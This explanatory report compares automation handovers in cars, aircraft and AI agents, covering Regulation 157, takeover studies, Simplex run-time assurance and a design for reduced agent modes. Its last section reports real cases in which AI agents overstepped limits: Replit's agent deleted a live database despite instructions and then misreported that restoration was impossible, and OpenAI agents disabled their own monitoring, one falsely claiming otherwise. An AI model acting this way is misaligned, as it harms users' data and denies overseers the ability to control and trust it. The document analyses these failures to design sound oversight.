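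Less serious events could provide an answer sooner. Airbus says the digital backup speed function activates more than once a day across the fleet, though some activations may be brief and harmless. Airlines could compare aircraft with and without the upgrade by how far they stray from their assigned altitude after losing airspeed data, and by how often their crews get a stall warning.

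## How do takeover requests in automated cars compare?

Some automated cars also hand control back to a person, but that person is a driver with no special training who may be watching a film. Regulators therefore specify what the car must do before, during and after the handover, in more detail than aviation rules do for an autopilot disconnection.

The usual scale of driving automation comes from SAE International, an engineering society, and runs from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise it constantly. At Level 3, the driver may look away from the road but must resume driving when the car issues a takeover request. At Level 4, a car that cannot continue reaches a minimal risk condition, such as a safe stop, without human help.

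### What Regulation 157 requires

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) contains the main international rules for Level 3. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads with a barrier between opposing traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. The first version limited these systems to 60 km/h. Since January 2023, the limit has been 130 km/h for cars that can change lanes during an automatic stop.

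The car must issue a takeover request as soon as it detects a failure that keeps it from meeting the regulation, or an unexpected condition it cannot handle, such as roadworks or missing lane markings. For a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before it gets there if the driver doesn't respond.

| Time after the request | What the car does |
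|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Shows a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and shuts off films and games on its own screens, but keeps driving |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Escalates the warning and adds a signal the driver can feel |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Starts an automatic stop with its hazard lights on, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s² |
| Standstill | Switches the system off and stays put until someone drives it away |

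At 130 km/h, a car covers about 361 metres in ten seconds. Braking at 4 m/s² then takes another nine seconds and 163 metres. A car that holds its speed until the automatic stop begins must therefore issue its request at least 524 metres before the end of the motorway. At 60 km/h, about 200 metres would be enough.

The ten seconds are a minimum, and the regulation sets no maximum. After a severe failure, however, the car may begin stopping immediately. The regulation allows for the possibility that such a car no longer meets all the other requirements.

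The car also has to check that the driver is available to take over. It must have detected at least two signs, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls, within the last 30 seconds. If it hasn't, it warns the driver, and after 15 seconds of warning it must issue a takeover request. If a driver fell asleep just after the car had detected two signs, the car could take 30 seconds to detect the problem, warn for 15 seconds and wait another ten before it began to stop. At 130 km/h, it would travel almost two kilometres in those 55 seconds.

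A driver who responds to a takeover request by holding the wheel gets control only if the car also confirms that they are attentive, for example because they are looking at the road. Drivers can also take over by steering, braking or accelerating firmly enough to override the system while holding the wheel. An airliner's autopilot disconnects without checking that the pilots are attentive. But a camera can show only where drivers are looking, not whether they have understood what they see.

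Regulation 157 forbids the layered step-down that Airbus uses. When the system switches off, the car may not automatically change to a simpler mode that continuously steers or controls speed. It may fade out its steering support to help the driver adjust, and emergency braking and stability control stay on. The rule removes one source of mode confusion, because a driver who has taken over doesn't have to work out whether the car is still steering or controlling speed.

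After an automatic stop, the driver cannot use the system again until the car is restarted, even if the original problem clears up. An A330 similarly stays in alternate law until it lands.

### How quickly do drivers take over?

In *"Take over!"*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) had 32 drivers do another task while a simulated car drove itself, then gave them either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle in their lane. Drivers given five seconds decided what to do sooner but drove worse, braking more and checking their mirrors less, so a quick reaction was partly a sign that the driver had skipped a step.

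Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, gave drivers no deadline for taking over. As 26 drivers travelled at about 113 km/h in a simulator, the car prompted them at random intervals to resume driving when they were ready. The median takeover time was about 4.6 seconds when they had been watching the road and 6.1 seconds when they had been reading. Individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds.

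In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies. Mean takeover times averaged about 2.7 seconds but ranged from 0.7 to almost 20. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device such as a phone or doing a task that required them to look away. They were faster if the request included a sound or vibration, if the situation was urgent, or if they had already done a takeover in the same experiment.

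Because urgency affects takeover times, the 2.7-second average is a poor guide to how much time drivers need. An experimenter who puts an obstacle five seconds ahead will mostly record takeovers under five seconds, because slower drivers crash or the car stops for them. Eriksson and Stanton's times are closer to what drivers choose, though drivers with no deadline may also take longer than necessary. The slowest of their drivers would have exceeded the ten-second minimum in Regulation 157, so even healthy, awake drivers would sometimes need an automatic stop.

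The obstacle experiments also test a handover that Regulation 157 is meant to prevent. A car that meets the regulation must be able to stop by itself behind a stationary vehicle at any speed the system works at. It must also brake or swerve by itself if a collision is imminent. Gold and colleagues' results matter most when the car has failed to detect the obstacle or can no longer brake properly.

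### Hands on the wheel, mind on the road

Most measurements of takeover time stop when the driver touches the wheel, presses a pedal or switches off the automation. *Transitioning to manual driving requires additional time after automation deactivation* (Vogelpohl, Kühn and colleagues, 2018) also tracked where drivers looked. About 90% of heavily distracted drivers had switched off the automation within seven or eight seconds, but they took 12 to 15 seconds to glance at a mirror and the speedometer, so for several seconds they were driving without having checked their speed or what was beside them.

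Steering takes longer still to settle. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) compared handovers at regular, predictable times with handovers triggered when the driver had looked away from the road for too long. Drivers did better with predictable handovers, but still needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering.

| What the driver has done | Typical time after the request |
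|---|---|
| Touched the controls or switched off the automation, in an urgent situation | 2–3 seconds |
| Taken over with no deadline | 5–6 seconds |
| Checked mirror and speed, after heavy distraction | 12–15 seconds |
| Steadied their steering | 35–40 seconds |

These times come from different simulators and tasks, so they don't describe any one driver's progress, but they suggest that a ten-second warning is long enough for most people to take hold of the car and too short for many of them to be driving normally. Whether that is dangerous depends on the road. On a straight, empty motorway, a driver can spend half a minute settling in without much risk, but someone who takes over just before roadworks may have to merge within that time.

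### Disengagement just before a crash

Level 2 systems have no ten-second transition, because the driver should already be supervising. In 2022, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) examined 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot, a Level 2 system, had hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles, most of them stationary. On average, Autopilot had disengaged less than one second before the first impact. At 113 km/h, a car covers about 31 metres in a second, which is less than it needs to stop even if the driver brakes at once.

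NHTSA's finding does not establish that the software was designed to switch off to avoid blame, as some commentators concluded. A system may switch off because it has only just detected a situation it cannot handle, or because the driver has braked late. Switching off also would not keep a crash out of the statistics, because NHTSA's 2021 reporting order covers any crash in which the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it. In 2026, NHTSA asked for permission to continue collecting this data for three more years, with simpler reporting.

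Even before the disengagement, the drivers had enough time to stop or steer away. Where video was available, they could have seen the scene ahead for an average of about eight seconds. Yet in the 11 crashes for which NHTSA had detailed data, none of the drivers took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact, probably because they were not watching the road closely enough. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to strengthen the checks on drivers' attention, and NHTSA later opened a second investigation into whether the recall had worked.

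### Where Level 3 stands in late 2026

Two of the first European carmakers to sell Level 3 are now withdrawing it. BMW no longer offers its system on the updated 7 Series. *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reports that the company blames weak demand but is continuing development. Mercedes has also stopped offering Level 3 for now, according to Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*. Stellantis said in 2025 that its system was ready, but never put it on sale.

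Analysts quoted in 凤凰网's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026) blame carmakers' retreat from Level 3 on the small range of conditions in which it works, its high cost and how little drivers use it. The carmaker also takes on part of the responsibility for driving while the system is on, so it must pay for more testing and accept more legal risk.

China, by contrast, gave its first conditional approvals for Level 3 cars in December 2025 and was working on a second batch in October 2026, according to a Global Times (2026) report on Volkswagen's permit to test such cars there. *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (TechNode, 2026) describes the country's first compulsory safety standard for Levels 3 and 4. Volkswagen is testing on public roads in Hefei and aims to have its technology ready by 2027, according to *Volkswagen begins Level 3 autonomous driving road tests in east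 China* (People's Daily Online, 2026). In December, BYD obtained a permit for tests at up to 120 km/h, according to *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (TechNode, 2026).

The UN's vehicle standards forum also approved wider rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two versions because countries belong to two different treaties. One is a global technical regulation, which each country still has to bring into its own law, as NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains. The other, UN Regulation 185, is not yet in force. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives countries six months to object, and the regulation will fail only if more than a fifth of them do.

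Both versions separate systems that need a "fallback user" from those that don't. According to Autocrypt's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a vehicle security company, a system that needs a fallback user must verify that the user is ready before it transfers control. If the user doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the new rules' name for a minimal risk condition. The new rules therefore keep the core of Regulation 157 but aren't restricted to lane keeping on motorways.

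The carmakers leaving Level 3 are focusing on more capable Level 2 systems, which cover more roads but require constant supervision. In January 2026, a UN working party endorsed rules that permit features previously restricted at Level 2. The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, calls the resulting technology "risky" in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). The concern is reasonable, because a driver who looks away at Level 2 may get no warning, whereas Level 3 allows the driver to look away and provides one. The better a Level 2 system drives, the harder it is to keep watching it, for the same reasons pilots struggle to monitor a reliable autopilot.

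### Cars and aircraft compared

| | Level 3 car under Regulation 157 | Airliner whose autopilot disconnects after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Warning time | Usually at least 10 seconds before the car starts to stop | Usually none; the alarm sounds as control passes |
| Operator training | A driving licence | Training on the aircraft type and regular simulator sessions |
| Crew size | One, possibly reading or watching a film | Two, both on duty |
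| Time before impact if nobody steers | Often a few seconds | Often minutes in cruise, seconds near the ground |
| Automation that remains | Emergency braking and stability control | From nearly full control laws down to direct law |
| Handling after the handover | Normal, unless the failure affects the steering or brakes | May change at the same moment |
| Safe stop | Yes, if the car can still steer and brake | None; the crew must fly on and land |

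Pilots in cruise often have time to work out what has happened before they act, but a driver whose car has stopped steering does not. A car 1.9 metres wide, travelling at 130 km/h in the middle of a 3.7-metre lane and pointing 1° off course, will cross the lane marking in about 1.4 seconds. In the BEA's simulation of Air France 447 without any pilot inputs, by contrast, the A330 banked only slowly and stayed close to its altitude.

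The safe stop probably matters most, because it determines what happens when the driver fails to respond. If drivers received a million takeover requests a year and failed to respond in time to one in 100, automatic stops would leave 10,000 cars standing on or beside a motorway instead of moving with nobody driving them. Those cars would still be a hazard, since the Teslas in NHTSA's investigation hit stationary vehicles, but most such stops should end without a crash. The regulation requires the car to choose the least risky place it can reach, which may be its own lane. An airliner has no equivalent of a safe stop, so its designers must rely on the crew or keep some automation flying.

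A safe stop and a long warning both require the automation to keep working after it requests a takeover. A car can give ten seconds' notice of the end of the motorway because nothing is wrong with it. If its main computer fails, the driver may get no more warning than a pilot does, unless a second computer can take over the driving. Aircraft designers can do more about this difference than about the others. Airbus's newer autopilots stay on after losses of air data that would have disconnected the older ones, which gives the crew something like the car's transition period.

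Training seems to matter less than might be expected, since pilots have far more of it than drivers and crews have still lost flyable aircraft after a handover. One reason is that a driver's car handles as usual after a takeover, whereas pilots may have to fly an aircraft that responds differently, after a failure they have never met outside a simulator. Drivers also get more practice at handovers, because a Level 3 car issues a takeover request at the end of every suitable stretch of road. Zhang and colleagues found that people respond faster after an earlier takeover, which suggests that this practice helps, although routine requests may also teach drivers to respond without looking for a hazard.

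Some training would still be worthwhile, if only to make sure drivers know which level of automation they are using. The FIA, an international federation of motoring clubs, warns in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that drivers can mistake hands-free assistance for self-driving. China plans stronger requirements for training and informing users, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

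The effect of crew size is harder to judge. A second pilot can read a checklist or notice a mistake, but Air France 447 crashed with both co-pilots at their controls throughout.

### A gradual handover

Control does not have to pass all at once. Huang, Lv and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Machine Adaptive Shared Control for Safe Automated Driving under Automation Degradation*, propose that a car with partly failing automation should hand over by degrees. The car's movement results from the sum of two commands:

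total command = driver's command + automation's command

The computer predicts where the automation's faulty command would take the car in the next half second. It gives the prediction a risk score, which rises as the car approaches the edge of the safe area or another vehicle. As the score rises, the limit on the automation's command falls and the driver has to contribute more.

Huang and colleagues found that the method compensated effectively for the degraded automation in tests of several driving scenarios. But it assumes that the driver is already monitoring the car and can feel that it needs more help. Half a second is far too short for someone who is reading, so the method suits Level 2 better than Level 3. It also creates a continuous range of intermediate states, which drivers could find even harder to keep track of than pilots find the versions of alternate law. Huang and colleagues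 accept that control must pass to the driver immediately if the automation fails completely.

### Counting takeovers

There is not yet enough public data to calculate how often real takeovers go wrong. Simulator drivers know they are in an experiment and cannot get hurt, and few people have driven Level 3 cars for long. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, has asked NHTSA to make companies report the distance driven with the automation on and state in each crash report whether the car had issued a request to intervene or begun moving to a minimal risk condition. Those figures would give a crash rate per kilometre, but calculating the risk of a handover would also require the number of requests that ended safely.

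## Can a simple trusted controller stand behind a learned one?

A Level 3 car stops by itself if the driver ignores a takeover request. Engineers use the same kind of simple, automatic fallback for controllers they cannot fully verify, such as neural networks, which learn their behaviour from data. A network may fly well in every test and still respond badly to a situation nobody tested. Run-time assurance lets the network fly only while a simpler, trusted controller could still keep the aircraft safe.

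### The Simplex architecture

The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues proposed in 1998. One of them, Lui Sha, later described the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity", according to Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*. It has four parts:

- The complex controller normally flies the aircraft. It can be a neural network, elaborate conventional software or a human pilot.
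- The backup controller is simple enough to verify, and continuously calculates its own command.
- The monitor checks whether the aircraft is about to cross a safety limit.
- The switch passes on either the complex controller's command or the backup's.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that the safety argument doesn't depend on how the complex controller works. Engineers can therefore replace or retrain it without verifying the whole system again.

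The monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches a limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall, travelling at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no brakes could stop it in time. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it is within the limits, and recoverable if the backup, starting from there, can keep every later state within them too. By these definitions, the car's state is admissible but not recoverable.

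*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a switching rule that keeps a system recoverable. At each check, the monitor predicts whether the backup could still keep the system within its limits if the complex controller ran for one more interval first. If so, the complex controller continues. If not, the backup takes over immediately. The previous check has already confirmed that a takeover at this point would keep the system within its limits.

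### When must the monitor switch?

Suppose a car is heading for a wall at speed v, and the backup brakes at a known rate b. The car needs this distance to stop:

stopping distance = v² / 2b

At 20 metres per second, with braking at 5 m/s², the car needs 40 metres to stop. If the monitor checked continuously and the brakes worked instantly, braking could start as late as 40 metres from the wall. The table shows what happens if the monitor checks every half second while the complex controller holds a steady speed.

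| Distance to wall | Distance after another half second | Distance needed to stop | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 m | 55 m | 40 m | Complex controller continues |
| 55 m | 45 m | 40 m | Complex controller continues |
| 45 m | 35 m | 40 m | Backup brakes now |

The car stops 5 metres short of the wall. If the monitor had waited for the next check, the car would have hit the wall at about 7 metres per second.

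Brakes that take a quarter of a second to respond would use up the whole 5-metre margin. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 50 metres to stop and hits the wall at about 6 metres per second, even if the brakes respond instantly. A monitor that allowed for both problems would switch at 55 metres instead of 45. On a dry road with quick brakes, the car would then stop 15 metres short of the wall, so the complex controller would have lost room it could have used safely.

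### Finding the recoverable states of an aircraft

One formula can identify the car's recoverable states, but an aircraft has many more variables, and calculating all its recoverable states in advance may be impractical. The monitor can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state at every check. The manoeuvre has to end somewhere safe. An aeroplane can't stop as a car can, but it might circle clear of obstacles until its fuel runs low.

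Long simulations take computing power and are more sensitive to errors in the model and the sensors. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes this as a continuing trade-off, because sets calculated in advance take little computation to check but tend to be too conservative.

Checking each manoeuvre during operation also means engineers don't have to prove in advance that the backup always works, as Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) show in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. If the latest plan fails the check, the system can follow the last plan that passed. In simulations, neural networks controlling groups of F-16s sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the checks prevented collisions.

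Designers also have to decide when the complex controller gets control back. In the traditional design it never does, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). The method proposed in that paper returns control and can retrain the network that caused the switch. If the backup returns control as soon as the danger passes, the complex controller may move the system straight back toward the limit, and the two may alternate rapidly. One remedy is to keep the backup in charge until the system meets a separate release condition.

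### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The US Air Force has used run-time assurance on F-16s since 2014, with a human pilot as the complex controller. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5 g. If that path comes too close to the terrain on a stored map, the system flies the manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot when the aircraft is clear of the ground.

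In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Cockpit warnings sounded, and an instructor in another aircraft told the student three times to recover. Handing control back to the unconscious pilot could not have helped, but Auto GCAS then pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

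Hobbs and colleagues report that the designers ranked their requirements: "do no harm", then "do not interfere", then "prevent collisions". Preventing collisions came last because the system can't do it when turned off, and one pilot thought a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch it off.

In 1995, researchers studied how late the system should act by having pilots dive towards the ground and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The designers concluded that an activation would not be a nuisance if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment the manoeuvre could work. An aircraft diving at 45° and 400 knots loses about 700 feet in that time.

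Auto GCAS doesn't activate during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed or very high angle of attack, or after a failure in a subsystem it depends on. Pilots can also interrupt it or turn it off. The Arizona recovery shows that the method can save an aircraft in service, but one success doesn't show how often it fails.

### The VISTA tests

A switch can be abrupt, so some designs blend the two commands instead. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report tests of such a system, called Guardrails, on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. The flights took place at Edwards Air Force Base in September 2024. Guardrails calculates

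command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

λ = e^(−βh)

Here h measures the smallest safety margin the aircraft would have if the backup took over now, and β sets how sharply the backup's share of control, λ, grows as that margin shrinks. At h = 0, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. This method applies control barrier functions, which are measures of safety that a controller must keep at or above zero.

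Suppose the pilot commands 0.5 g just above an altitude floor, while the backup commands 1.5 g. If λ, the weight on the backup's command, is 0.2, the aircraft gets 0.7 g and its path curves downwards. At 0.5 it gets 1 g, which keeps its path roughly straight, and at 0.8 it gets 1.3 g and starts to pull up.

Guardrails completed all 14 test points over five flights, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. In the altitude test, the aircraft stayed between a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet, and the pilot kept some control throughout.

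However, the aircraft bobbed gently up and down while the pilot pushed against the floor. As the backup raised the aircraft away from the limit, λ fell and the pilot's push took effect again. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the oscillation by giving the backup more authority near the limit, but they considered it more important for the pilot to keep adequate control there.

The tests also exposed limits of the model behind the guarantee. The model treated the aircraft as a point with zero angle of attack and ignored wind. The real aircraft exceeded its load factor limits by fractions of a g because its response was more complex than the model assumed. In some tests it also lost speed rapidly, and Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack. A system that protects only altitude could bring an aircraft closer to a stall by pulling up.

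An AI pilot can fly the VISTA, but a human flew it in these tests, as in the Arizona incident. The results therefore support the safety layer itself more than its use with any particular learned controller. Nagarajan and colleagues describe an experimental aircraft that flew over two decades with a controller containing a neural network, but its backup was a human safety pilot.

### Standards for learned components

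*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), from the international standards organisation ASTM, gives drone designers a framework for run-time assurance, and parts of it may also suit crewed aircraft. ASTM published the first edition in 2017. The framework extends the Simplex design with an input manager, which checks incoming data before the monitor and backup use it.

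Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the revision, explain two of its central ideas. The trusted parts must meet the same assurance level that the complex controller's job would normally require. For every condition where the complex controller may operate, there must also be a monitor that can detect its misbehaviour and a backup that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designers must add it or prohibit flight in that condition.

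The standard allows a person to serve as a backup. In one of its examples, a learning autopilot has an automatic backup, and the pilot serves as a second backup by disengaging the autopilot or taking the controls. A test pilot expecting trouble may do this well, but an airline pilot would face the familiar problems of a sudden handover.

EASA's proposals focus more on the learned component. Its first regulatory proposal on AI, published in November 2025, covers systems that assist people (Level 1) or work with them under human oversight (Level 2). Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025) reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that this work was still under way in September 2026.

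In June 2026, EASA also released draft guidance on Level 3, in which the human user may be remote or absent. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. EASA (2026) set 12 August as the deadline for comments.

Under EASA's approach, developers must define the conditions in which a learned component will operate, show that its training data represent those conditions, and test how well it handles variations. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) writes that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes another block of the framework, on mitigating safety risks, where an external monitor would probably fit.

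Aircraft are likely to need both kinds of evidence, because a monitor that keeps a poor network from flying the aircraft into the ground does not improve the network's performance. If the backup had to take over every few minutes, the flight might be safe but would have little practical use.

### How does this differ from reversion?

Run-time assurance can act when nothing has broken, unlike most reversions in airliners, because an approaching limit triggers it. It also gives control to a simpler controller instead of leaving more of the flying to the pilot. The protections in Airbus's normal law resemble run-time assurance more closely than Airbus's reversions do, since they also override a pilot who is about to exceed a limit.

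An autopilot may also hand over too late, whereas a Simplex monitor switches while the backup still has room to act. Eraslan and colleagues tested a similar approach with people in a simulator, using the remaining range of the control surfaces to indicate when the pilot should take over.

An aircraft with run-time assurance still needs reversion modes, because the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. On Qantas 72, Airbus's stall protection responded to a false angle of attack, and a Simplex monitor given the same value could have made the same error. Auto GCAS deals with this by turning itself off when a subsystem it needs has failed, much as an Airbus drops protections when it loses air data.

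### What the method requires

Designers must be able to express safety as a limit the aircraft can measure. Height above terrain works well, but a learned vision system that mistakes a taxiway for a runway may not cross any such limit until it is too late. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the method to perception by pairing learned and verifiable components. Measurable limits are also scarce for much of the work people give to language-model agents.

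The backup must work from every state in which the monitor might activate it, and for as long as necessary. Auto GCAS has to fly for only a few seconds before returning control to the pilot. If a learned autopilot became untrustworthy early in a flight with no pilot on board, its backup would have to fly the rest of the way and land.

A backup that capable may make the complex controller unnecessary. Hobbs and colleagues advise against run-time assurance when a simple controller can meet the requirements alone, because the extra parts add cost and can fail.

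## What carries over to AI systems that hand work back to people?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using software tools to do things like search files or change settings on a company's servers. If it gets stuck or someone stops it, a person has to finish or undo the work. That person is in much the same position as a pilot whose autopilot has just disconnected.

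The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish drew this comparison in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), which includes Air France 447 among its case studies. Elish argued that when a highly automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the person nearest the controls, even if that person had little influence over the outcome, and warned that AI systems could repeat the pattern. EASA's remark that a human "in the loop" is not enough concerns the design of AI for aviation. Bainbridge's argument that automation erodes skills its operators still occasionally need could apply to any automated process.

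The idea that an agent should step down through reduced modes, as an Airbus does, goes beyond these claims. It is an inference from aviation, and the evidence for it comes mostly from accidents and incidents, not from experiments on agents.

### An agent with three reduced modes

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to run its software. The agent releases new versions of programs, adds servers when traffic rises and repairs databases. The shop gives it three reduced modes (the details are invented):

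| Mode | Trigger | Message to the person on call | Task left to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo-only | Over 2% of payments fail for five minutes after a change by the agent | "Agent can restart programs, add servers and undo releases. It cannot release software or change databases. Cause unknown." | Decide whether to allow any blocked change |
| Proposal | Payment data missing for two minutes | "Agent can read and propose. It cannot change anything. No payment data since 02:14." | Test payments by hand, then carry out or reject each proposal |
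| Stopped | The agent's account of its work does not match a separate log, the agent tries to alter its monitoring, or a person presses stop | "Agent disconnected. All changes frozen. Version 417 running. Storage full in about 15 hours." | Run the shop from written procedures |

At 02:00, the agent releases version 418 of the payment program, which also changes how the database stores payments. Failures rise to 3%, and at 02:08 the agent drops to undo-only mode. It restores version 417, and failures return to normal. At 02:14 the payment data stops arriving, so at 02:16 the agent drops to proposal mode. It then reports that it has undone the whole release. But the log shows that the database change is still in place, so the agent loses all its access.

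### Are intermediate levels worth having?

If the shop could only switch its agent on or off, it would have lost the agent at 02:08, just when it needed help undoing the release.

An incident in July 2025 illustrates the demand for something in between. A coding agent from the software company Replit deleted the investor Jason Lemkin's live database after he had told it to make no changes. Replit's chief executive then promised a mode that would let customers plan with the agent without letting it change their code. Lemkin had only given the agent an instruction, which it was able to ignore, so a reduced mode has to take away the agent's access.

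Evidence from aviation is mixed on whether a system should step down to a partly automated mode before handing over all the work. Alternate law keeps an Airbus easy to fly after many failures, but the crew of Air France 447 may not have understood which protections it had removed. For cars, UN Regulation 157 forbids an automated lane-keeping system from switching automatically to partial driving assistance when it is deactivated.

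The person on call has more time than a pilot or driver to read a message and look up what a mode allows, because the shop's software will usually run for a while if nobody touches it. Intermediate modes therefore seem better suited to this agent than to cars, provided that there are only a few and each removes a whole class of action, such as changing databases. With a dozen overlapping modes, the person on call would have the same problem pilots have with alternate law.

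### Triggers the agent cannot change

An angle-of-attack vane can send false data, but it cannot switch off the computer that compares its readings with those of the other vanes. A software agent that maintains a company's systems can also be responsible for the monitors that check its work, so it may be able to switch them off.

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two such cases, which OpenAI reported in October 2026. One agent had suppressed security alerts, and another had removed a monitoring connection while moving a program. Both had considered whether to keep the safeguards, then treated routine instructions as permission to weaken them. The second agent falsely told its user that it had left the monitor in place. OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

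Two incidents are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that a trigger within the agent's reach can fail during ordinary work, without anyone attacking the system. They also show why the shop should compare the agent's account of its work with a log that the agent cannot edit.

In the example, the monitor runs under a separate account and takes its payment figures from the shop's bank. Missing data counts as a reason to step down, so an agent that cut the connection would lose access instead of gaining freedom. The drawback of this separation is that people have to maintain the monitor themselves. The monitor's data also has to come from a separate source. The X-31 had two air data computers, but both relied on the same iced-up probe.

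### How much work does the person inherit?

Each message lists what the agent can still do and what it can't, because "Undo-only mode" on its own would be as unhelpful as "ALTN LAW". The first message also states that the cause is unknown, because the monitor has measured failed payments but can't determine why they failed.

A list of lost functions is enough for a pilot who can see the horizon and the instruments. The person on call who takes over from an AI agent also needs to know what the agent was doing, which may be a large task. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The best public models now have time horizons of up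 to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months.

An AI system with a 27-hour horizon fails half of its attempts at tasks of that length. A person who took over near the end of a failed attempt could inherit work that would take a person more than three working days to do. If understanding that work took a tenth of the time needed to do it, they would spend 2.7 hours reading before making any decisions. At the current doubling rate, horizons would grow about tenfold in a year, and the reading time would grow by the same factor.

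The exact time horizons are less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied METR's assumptions and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the spread between individual people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30, so human time is an uneven measure of difficulty.

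Work inside companies may also come in smaller pieces. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of task length extrapolated from METR's data with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If Naam is right, a typical handover today involves minutes or hours of work, not days.

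The kind of work handed back matters as well as the amount. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and that its staff judged none of them useful. If agents finish the parts a computer can check and get stuck on the rest, people will mostly inherit questions of judgement. The shop's agent could therefore keep a short running record of what it has changed, what is unfinished and which choices are still open. The separate log can confirm the changes, but the person would have to treat the agent's reasons with caution.

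### Testing the fallback

After Replit's agent deleted the database, it told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. Lemkin tried anyway, and the restoration worked. An operator who had rehearsed a restoration would have known not to rely on the agent's claim.

Aircraft manufacturers must show that a degraded aircraft can keep flying and land. The shop can do something similar by restoring its database from a copy every month and timing the restore. It can also disconnect the agent on a quiet afternoon to see whether the frozen software keeps working. This test might reveal that only the agent had been renewing a security certificate that the payment program needs.

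A test should also expose a flaw in the example. The agent changed the database eight minutes before undo-only mode began, and going back to version 417 did not reverse that change. A run-time assurance monitor would have checked before the change whether the fallback could still recover the system. The shop could do the same by making the agent save and verify a full copy of the database before any change it can't undo.

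### Do people keep the skills they need?

Some of the best data on skill loss among people who use AI come from medicine.

*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. The researchers looked only at examinations done without the tool, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. All of them had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the fall.

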